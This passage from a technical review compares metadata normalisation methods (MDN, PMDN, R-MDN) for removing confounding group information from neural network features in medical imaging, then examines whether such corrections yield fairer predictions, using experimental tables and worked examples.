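The synthetic images, with their accuracy ceiling of 83.3% for a network that ignores the metadata, show the effect of batch size clearly. Lu and colleagues used MDN either in the first fully connected layer alone or in the convolutional layers as well:

| Batch size | dcor², fully connected only | Accuracy | dcor², convolutional too | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.189 | 90.7% | 0.181 | 89.5% |
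| 1,000 | 0.043 | 86.7% | 0.017 | 82.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 82.4% | 0.003 | 83.4% |

With batches of 200, the network with MDN in both places still obtained 56% of the possible gain from using the metadata. A batch of 2,000 is the whole dataset, so the estimate is exact. Accuracy then matched the ceiling, and dcor² was almost zero. The large batch alone does not explain this result, because batch normalisation (BN) left dcor² at 0.273 with the same batch size.

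On data about people, MDN reduced the dependence on metadata in all three experiments. Performance is average accuracy for faces and brain scans, and mean average precision for videos:

| Data | dcor²: baseline | BN | MDN | Performance: baseline | BN | MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, skin shade | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 93.4% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Brain scans, study | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 37.8% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
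| Videos, scene | 0.307 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 42.4% | 39.7% | 40.3% |

For faces, the improvement came from women, for whom dcor² fell from 0.14 in the baseline to 0.06 with MDN. For men, it rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy on the darkest skin shade was 91.0% with MDN, 87.6% in the baseline and 88.5% with BN, and the 95% confidence interval for MDN does not overlap with either of the other two.

The average for brain scans combines large gains and large losses. MDN correctly classified a larger share of healthy people than BN did (41.7% against 9.6%) and of people with only cognitive impairment (73.7% against 54.6%), but a smaller share of people with only HIV (32.4% against 62.2%) and of people with both conditions (42.0% against 55.9%). The network relied less on the source of the scan, but whether it was a better diagnostic tool depends on which mistakes matter most.

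These batches contained only 80 scans, fewer than the batches in the synthetic test where MDN struggled. Their fixed mix of studies and diagnoses may have helped, since it removes random variation in group sizes. But a fixed mix distorts the estimate unless $X^\top X$ describes the same mix.

In the video experiment, precision fell from 42.4% to 40.3%. Lu and colleagues suggest that MDN may have removed a shortcut or useful features. The estimate was also difficult because, with 256 clips per batch and 50 scenes, there were only about five clips per scene on average. They expect larger batches, or statistics gathered over several batches, to help.

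### Learning the coefficients: PMDN

Vento and colleagues wanted a correction that did not depend on the batch size. They observed that MDN contains one optimisation problem inside another. The network chooses its weights $W$ to minimise the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$, while the layer chooses $\beta$ to minimise the squared residuals. Their 2022 method, PMDN (a penalty approach to MDN), combines the two goals:

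$$\min_{W,\beta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\psi(f-X\beta),y\big)+\lambda\,\lVert f-X\beta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\psi$ stands for the later layers. In practice, training alternates between two steps. It holds the weights fixed and moves $\beta$ a little towards smaller residuals, then holds $\beta$ fixed and updates the weights to improve the predictions. Each step has its own learning rate, which takes over the role of $\lambda$.

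If $X$ has one column per group and the squared residuals are averaged over the batch, the first step becomes

$$\beta_g\leftarrow\beta_g+2\eta\,\frac{m_g}{m}\,(\bar f_g-\beta_g),$$

where $m_g$ of the $m$ samples in the batch belong to group $g$. With a learning rate of 0.05 and half the batch from the group, the coefficient moves 5% of the way to the group's batch mean. If it starts at 0 and the batch mean is 2, it becomes 0.1. The coefficients therefore accumulate information over many batches, however small. But they lag behind when the features change quickly, and they adapt more slowly for small groups. For a group that makes up 10% of the batch, the step covers only 1% of the distance.

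On the synthetic images, PMDN gave consistent results for all batch sizes from 200 to 2,000. Vento and colleagues then tested it on the 1,262 brain scans, with the study (site), age and sex as metadata. They compared it with MDN and with adversarial training, in which an additional part of the network tries to predict the metadata and the earlier layers learn to make it fail. The measures are the same as in the earlier comparison with BN:

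| Batch size | Method | Site (dcor²) | Age | Sex | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Adversarial | 0.086 | 0.408 | 0.154 | 26.5% |
| 20 | MDN | 0.132 | 0.235 | 0.172 | 41.2% |
| 20 | PMDN | 0.155 | 0.213 | 0.141 | 51.3% |
| 240 | Adversarial | 0.110 | 0.382 | 0.172 | 27.8% |
| 240 | MDN | 0.137 | 0.185 | 0.173 | 46.2% |
| 240 | PMDN | 0.158 | 0.180 | 0.166 | 51.9% |

PMDN was the most accurate at every batch size, with 50.7% accuracy at both 80 and 160. MDN's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 46.2% as batches grew, which fits the idea that small batches had harmed it.

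However, PMDN's outputs had a higher dcor² with the site than MDN's at three of the four batch sizes, so PMDN did not remove more information about the site. This may not be a fault, because a network that diagnosed everyone correctly would have a dcor² of about 0.13 with the site, and more accurate outputs should come closer to that figure.

Adversarial training had the lowest site values at two of the four sizes, but its accuracy was barely above the 25% a constant answer would achieve. Outputs with little information about the diagnosis can easily contain little about the site too. Even so, the model's outputs remained strongly correlated with age. Vento and colleagues blame the difficulty of training against several metadata variables at once.

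PMDN's accuracy may not come from the penalty alone. The researchers also placed layer normalisation before the first two PMDN layers to stabilise training, and they did not report a version of MDN with the same addition.

### Updating the regression with every sample: R-MDN

Shah and colleagues found PMDN difficult to tune and its results inconsistent between runs. Their 2025 method, recursive metadata normalisation (R-MDN), returns to the exact least-squares formula but updates it as samples arrive. It stores the coefficients $\beta$ and the matrix $P=(X^\top X)^{-1}$. A new sample with metadata $x$ and feature value $f$ adds $xx^\top$ to $X^\top X$, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the new inverse directly:

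$$k=\frac{Px}{1+x^\top Px},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta+k\,(f-x^\top\beta),\qquad P\leftarrow P-k\,x^\top P .$$

The term in brackets is the error of the old prediction, and $k$ determines how far it moves the coefficients. Suppose again that each group has its own column, and that the network has processed nine samples from B with a mean of 2. The entry of $P$ for B is 1/9, so $k$ is 1/10. If the next value from B is 4, the coefficient for B rises to 2.2, the exact mean of the ten values, and the coefficient for A does not change. R-MDN counts the samples it has received, which avoids MDN's error when a batch has an unusual mix of groups.

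As with MDN, the regression includes the label, and the layer subtracts only the metadata part. A version of the formula handles whole batches, but its computation grows with the cube of the batch size, so it suits small batches. Old samples also continue to influence the regression, even though their features were computed with earlier weights. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the stored values are therefore only estimates, but found them reliable in practice.

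R-MDN also works in vision transformers, which process the samples of a batch in parallel. MDN would have to interrupt that processing to collect statistics from the whole batch, while R-MDN can use its stored state.

Shah and colleagues compared all three methods on 2,048 synthetic images, with 100 runs for each batch size. The dcor² values are averages over the two classes, and the distance is the gap between the accuracy and the ceiling in percentage points:

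| Batch size | dcor²: MDN | PMDN | R-MDN | Distance: MDN | PMDN | R-MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 256 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.012 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

With batches of two, MDN made the features almost completely dependent on the metadata, whereas the uncorrected network had a dcor² of about 0.40. Inaccurate coefficients are the likely cause. Suppose a feature does not vary with age but the stored coefficient is 0.1 per year. Subtracting $x^\top\beta$ then adds an age effect, so the feature differs by 3 between identical images of patients aged 30 and 60.

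With large batches, MDN did at least as well as R-MDN. It also worked with smaller batches than in the original experiment, where dcor² was still 0.181 at a batch size of 200. The batch size below which MDN fails evidently depends on training details. PMDN got worse with the largest batches, perhaps because 100 passes through the data then allow only 200 updates of its coefficients.

Shah and colleagues developed R-MDN mainly for continual learning, where data arrive in stages and their make-up changes over time. On synthetic images whose classes and metadata both changed over five stages, a plain convolutional network was on average 28 percentage points from the ceiling, compared with 13 for MDN networks trained on single stages, 7 for adversarial training, 5 for PMDN and 2 for R-MDN. In a vision transformer, R-MDN reduced the distance from 11 points to 6.

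### Skin lesions and Alzheimer's disease

The next test used 10,015 images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. Age was the metadata variable, and most images in the early stages came from younger patients. The table shows results after the last stage, with standard deviations across the stages' test sets:

| Version of the vision transformer | dcor² with age | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.086 ± 0.034 | 71.0% |
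| Adversarial training | 0.054 ± 0.053 | 72.5% |
| PMDN before the output | 0.260 ± 0.062 | 67.5% |
| R-MDN before the output | 0.048 ± 0.025 | 69.2% |
| R-MDN there and after attention in every block | 0.093 ± 0.063 | 55.0% |
| R-MDN there and at the end of every block | 0.074 ± 0.056 | 52.9% |
| PackNet | 0.047 ± 0.030 | 68.5% |

PMDN tripled the dependence on age that it was supposed to remove. Coefficients that lagged behind the changing features could have caused this, but this was not tested.

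A single R-MDN layer nearly halved dcor², but PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each stage to avoid forgetting earlier ones, reached the same value without using age. This makes it hard to credit the low value to the regression alone. Adding R-MDN to two other methods against forgetting gives clearer evidence, since dcor² fell from 0.094 to 0.059 with one and from 0.051 to 0.035 with the other. However, R-MDN worsened performance on stages the network had not yet trained on, with a score of 0.40 compared with 0.51 without correction.

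For Alzheimer's disease, Shah and colleagues used 3,880 brain scans from 573 people, divided into five stages by year, with age and sex as metadata:

| Diagnosis | dcor²: no correction | PMDN | R-MDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.25 ± 0.22 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.08 ± 0.06 |
| Healthy | 0.20 ± 0.14 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |

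R-MDN lowered the value in all three categories, while PMDN lowered it in only two. The figures for Alzheimer's disease are the least certain, because the first stage contained just six scans from people with the disease. The other two networks had slightly higher average accuracy, but R-MDN predicted later stages better. The opposite happened with the skin lesions, so the method does not reliably improve performance on future data.

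### Group information that a linear correction leaves or adds

All three methods correct each feature separately and remove only linear effects. Lu and colleagues argue that corrections in several successive layers can gradually remove non-linear effects. Their synthetic results support this, since dcor² was 0.003 with MDN in both kinds of layer and 0.028 with one layer alone. But in the skin-lesion transformer, using more R-MDN layers reduced accuracy by 14 to 16 points without lowering dcor².

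A linear correction can even make the group easier to recognise. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested non-linear classifiers on features corrected by ordinary regression. As an extreme case, they treated the label itself as the confounder and regressed it out of the features, which should have made prediction harder. Random forests and small neural networks each became more accurate on seven of ten public datasets. In one set of banking data, the AUROC of a simple decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. It was still 0.99 after they shuffled the features to destroy any real information, so the regression must have put the label into them.

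One cause is that many samples share exactly the same value. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.40 in group A and 0.43 in group B. Subtracting each group's mean leaves A with the values −0.40 and 0.60 and B with −0.43 and 0.57. The groups no longer have any value in common, so a classifier sensitive to small differences can identify every sample's group.

The zeros that a ReLU produces are identical values of this kind. In the earlier example with an evenly mixed batch, the group means after the ReLU were 0.06 for A and 0.77 for B. If MDN comes next, every zero from A becomes −0.06 and every zero from B becomes −0.77. Vento and colleagues placed MDN after the ReLUs in their brain-scan network, but before them in the synthetic test. They did not vary the position in either experiment, so how much it matters is unknown.

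He and colleagues measured how much information can remain after a linear correction, using celebrity photographs, 85 pairs of attributes and four pretrained networks. They applied the method from *LEACE*, which makes the group means equal on the data used to fit it. On new photographs, a linear classifier could then barely recognise the hidden attribute (average AUROC 0.54 to 0.55), but a small neural network still achieved 0.86 to 0.90.

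### Metadata at inference

MDN, PMDN and R-MDN subtract $x^\top\beta$ at inference, so they need every new person's metadata. They have no coefficient for a hospital that was not in the training data.

The same requirement applies when researchers correct the features of a finished network. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) regressed age, sex and race out of chest X-ray features in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*. For one network, the AUROC of a linear classifier for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, while the average AUROC for the diagnoses fell by only 1.39%. They did not test non-linear classifiers. Their method fits a new regression to each set of new patients. It cannot process one patient alone, because the regression would fit that patient perfectly and leave a residual of zero.

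*LEACE* needs no metadata at inference because it learns one fixed transformation of the features and applies it to everyone. It finds the combination of features that is linearly related to the group and removes it, but this also removes differences within each group. If there is only one feature and its group means differ, *LEACE* has to replace every value with the overall mean, whereas MDN keeps each person's distance from their group's mean.

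In the chest X-rays, this transformation reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues then changed it to remove only differences between patients with the same diagnosis, much as MDN does by including the label. This raised the AUROC to 0.865, and the method needed neither the diagnosis nor the tube status of new patients. With both versions, a non-linear classifier that knew the diagnosis could still detect the chest tube with an AUROC of about 0.77.

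## Do features that depend less on the group give fairer predictions?

Metadata normalisation (MDN) and similar corrections are meant to make features depend less on the group, but the prediction is what matters to patients. Demographic parity requires a network to make positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the true positive rate and false positive rate to each be the same across groups.

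### What independent features guarantee

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, connect these criteria to the features. If the features are independent of the group, any prediction computed from them is too, and the network satisfies demographic parity. If the features are independent of the group among people with the same label, the network satisfies equalised odds.

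Take the earlier example in which 60% of group A and 20% of group B are ill. A perfect diagnosis satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 40 percentage points. A network with completely independent features has to flag the same share of both groups, say 40%. Even at its best, it then misses a third of the ill patients in A and wrongly flags a quarter of the healthy people in B. In general, if $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the shares who are ill, the two error rates satisfy

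$$e_A+e_B\ge|\pi_A-\pi_B| .$$

Here the two groups' error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. If the network flags 60% of each group instead, it can diagnose everyone in A correctly, but all the errors are then in B.

Even when illness rates are equal across groups, a feature that is independent of the group can give unfair predictions. Suppose half of each group is ill. In group A, the feature is 1 for ill people and 0 for healthy people, while in group B it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of illness. The feature is 1 for half of each group, so it is independent of the group, but a diagnosis based on it is right for everyone in A and only half of B. The squared distance correlation (dcor²) between the feature and the group would be above zero only if computed separately for ill and healthy people.

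Even equalised odds does not imply equal accuracy. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the network is right for 86% of A and 82% of B, because B has more healthy people and the network is less accurate for them. These guarantees also require exact independence. A small dcor² is not enough, because the network's output may rely heavily on the few features that still depend on the group.

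### Sex and puberty in adolescent brain scans

Shah and colleagues measured both dependence and errors on 10,686 scans from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which recruited children aged 9 and 10 in the United States. The network had to recognise each child's sex. The confounder was the stage of puberty, which the children rated from 1 to 5. Girls averaged 2.2 and boys 1.4, so a network could use signs of puberty as evidence that a child was a girl.

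The researchers trained with batches of 128, the most that fitted into memory, and placed the corrections after every layer except the last. Boys appear to be the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of boys recognised correctly and the true negative rate is the share of girls. The table gives averages over five folds, with the standard deviation of the gap:

| Version | dcor², boys | dcor², girls | True positive rate minus true negative rate (points) | Accuracy |
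|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.013 | 0.022 | −2.9 ± 1.6 | 86.9% |
| Regression on the pixels | 0.017 | 0.024 | −3.7 ± 5.9 | 84.9% |
| Adversarial training | 0.013 | 0.015 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | 81.6% |
| MDN | 0.033 | 0.062 | −0.2 ± 8.4 | 87.6% |
| PMDN | 0.003 | 0.011 | −4.3 ± 3.0 | 86.4% |
| R-MDN | 0.010 | 0.009 | −0.2 ± 1.8 | 85.1% |

PMDN's features depended least on the group on average, but it had the widest average gap. MDN was supposed to remove this dependence but more than doubled it, as it had with small batches of synthetic images. MDN also had the highest accuracy, so accuracy and dependence rose together, as they did with batch normalisation on faces.

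MDN's average gap of −0.2 points is misleading because some of its networks recognised boys much better and others recognised girls much better, so the differences cancelled out. Overall accuracy varied by only 0.7 points between folds, so the networks were about equally good at the task but biased towards different answers. R-MDN combined low dependence with a small and fairly stable gap, but lost 1.8 points of accuracy.

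The gap is a weak test of fairness, however, because moving the network's decision threshold can trade errors on boys for errors on girls without changing any features. This could probably close the uncorrected network's gap while keeping its accuracy at about 87%.

The gap also does not measure equalised odds for puberty, which would require comparing girls at an early stage with girls at a late stage, and doing the same for boys. A network that relied on signs of puberty would tend to misclassify girls who had barely started it and boys who were far along. If the two errors were equally common, the gap would be zero.

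Maps of the brain regions that most influenced the predictions give more direct evidence. The uncorrected network used the cerebellum, the region most affected by the confounder, while the R-MDN network did not. But the cerebellum also differs between the sexes at this age, so R-MDN may have discarded some real sex differences along with the signs of puberty.

### The case against removing group information

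In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue that removing group information can improve accuracy only under particular causal assumptions. They divide an image into features caused by the disease, such as a skin lesion, and features caused by the group, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if the group features add no information about the diagnosis once the disease features are known.

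Removing group features from a network makes a difference only if the training data are biased, meaning that these features help to predict the label. Without that bias, training does not lead the network to encode them, so there is nothing to remove. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, the features are predictive there too, and a network without them predicts less well. Removal can therefore help only if the bias disappears between training and use.

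Jones and colleagues tested 11 combinations of a medical image collection and an attribute such as age or sex. When training and test images came from the same source, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups. They then altered one group's training data in three ways and tested on unaltered data. Removal helped the disadvantaged group when they had corrupted its images, provided the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when they had dropped some of the group's samples or changed its labels. The losses were largest where the group was hard to recognise, perhaps because signs of the group and of the disease were then entangled.

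The proof assumes that ordinary training stores only what helps to predict the label. Real networks store more, as Parikh and colleagues found on five tables of data and two chest X-ray tasks. To increase the difference between groups, they removed half the positive cases from one group. They then made the features approximately independent of the group, either overall or within each class. Here are the results for Dutch census data and for detecting fluid in the lungs:

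| Data | Features | AUROC, recognising the group | AUROC, main task | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | ordinary | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Census | independent overall | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Census | independent within each class | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| X-rays | ordinary | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| X-rays | independent overall | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
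| X-rays | independent within each class | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the census data, overall independence lowered AUROC by 19 points and made the error rates far less equal. On the X-rays, the ordinary network encoded sex much more strongly than the diagnosis required, and removing most of that information lowered AUROC by only one point. Across all seven tasks, overall independence widened the equalised odds gap in four and narrowed it in three. Independence within each class narrowed it in six, and the exception was a dataset with fewer than 80 rows in one category.

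This favours including the label in MDN's regression, which aims to make features independent of the group within each class, at least for linear effects. But if ill patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, aligning the groups within each class hides that difference. Predicted risks also become less reliable. On the X-rays, the gap between average predicted risk and the actual frequency of disease differed by 1 percentage point between the sexes with ordinary features, and by 7 points after alignment within each class.

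### When the group is a shortcut that fails at a new site

The argument for removal is strongest when a network will be used somewhere else. Suppose a feature averages 1 in ill people and −1 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At the first hospital, 80% of group A and 20% of group B are ill. At a second hospital, half of each group is ill. A network that also uses the group learns to diagnose members of A more readily:

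| Network | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital | Ill patients detected in A | Ill patients detected in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the feature only | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Uses the feature and the group | 89% | 79% | 95% | 62% |

Using the group pays off at the first hospital and backfires at the second, while ill members of B fare worse at both.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five collections from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. On the Boston X-rays, networks that encoded more about patients' group membership tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was recognising X-rays without disease.

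In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at other sites. Yang and colleagues therefore compared ways of choosing a network using only the Boston data, after excluding networks with poor overall performance. Over 42 tests at other sites, choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the group gave smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods they compared, adversarial removal of group information produced the smallest average gap at new sites.

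This does not contradict the proof by Jones and colleagues, which covers test data from the same source as the training data. The experiments also measured different outcomes. Jones and colleagues looked at each group's accuracy, while Yang and colleagues looked at the gap between groups, which can shrink because the better-off group does worse.

Models can also use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that models which recognised cancer types well in tissue images also tended to recognise the medical centre well, which casts doubt on their accuracy at new centres. It also argues that signs of the centre and of biology probably overlap, so removing one would damage the other.

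*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) confirmed that information about the centre can affect the classification of whole slides when centre and label are correlated. ComBat, a common correction that estimates and removes each centre's offset and scale, did not consistently help. For brain scans, *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) traced demographic information mainly to anatomy. Image contrast contributed a weaker signal that did not carry over to other sites. Removing the contrast signal therefore seems less likely to discard useful signs of disease than removing the anatomical one.

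### Choosing the groups to correct for

A correction can also fail because it uses the wrong groups, as Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. For one task, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, they selected training images so that the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test images, the presence of a pacemaker was unrelated to the diagnosis. A network that relied on pacemakers could then be less accurate for one sex, even though sex did not cause the problem.

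Rebalancing the training data by sex would change nothing, because each sex already supplied half the images and half of each sex had the disease. Pacemakers would still match the diagnosis in 87.5% of images. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis removes this overall correlation.

The table shows averages over four datasets and two methods of reweighting. In the other datasets, different attributes played the roles of sex and pacemaker:

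| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Pacemaker, diagnosis and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |

Correcting by sex was no better than correcting by random groups. The gaps have standard deviations of about 2 to 5 points, so the small increases could be due to chance. The accuracy gains from the pacemaker groups are much clearer. Alloula and colleagues also tested a method that aligns the features of different groups within each class. When they used it on the attribute corresponding to sex, AUROC fell by up to 0.14 on a dataset of coloured digits. Similarly, regressing sex out of the features with MDN would not remove the effect of pacemakers.

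### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

In their 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues also compared 13 methods with ordinary training on the same seven datasets. They tuned every method separately on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours. Most methods designed for fairness did not significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training. The benchmark included LAFTR, a form of adversarial training, but not MDN or its successors.

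LAFTR made the network better for both groups on three of the seven datasets. On three others, it helped the group that was already better off and harmed the other group. It brought the network closer to equalised odds on only two of the seven.

The most reliable method, RandAugment, does not use the group label. It applies random changes to the training images, such as rotations, so that the network learns from more varied examples. Tan and colleagues classed it as improving results for both groups on all seven datasets, but the average gap between the groups widened on five of them because the better-off group gained more.

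The same network can also improve on one fairness criterion and get worse on another. On images of skin lesions, with age as the group, LAFTR raised the equalised odds score from 86.8 to 93.3 out of 100. But AUROC for the worse-off age group fell from 84.7% to 81.7%, and the gap in AUROC between the age groups grew from 4.1 to 6.2 points.
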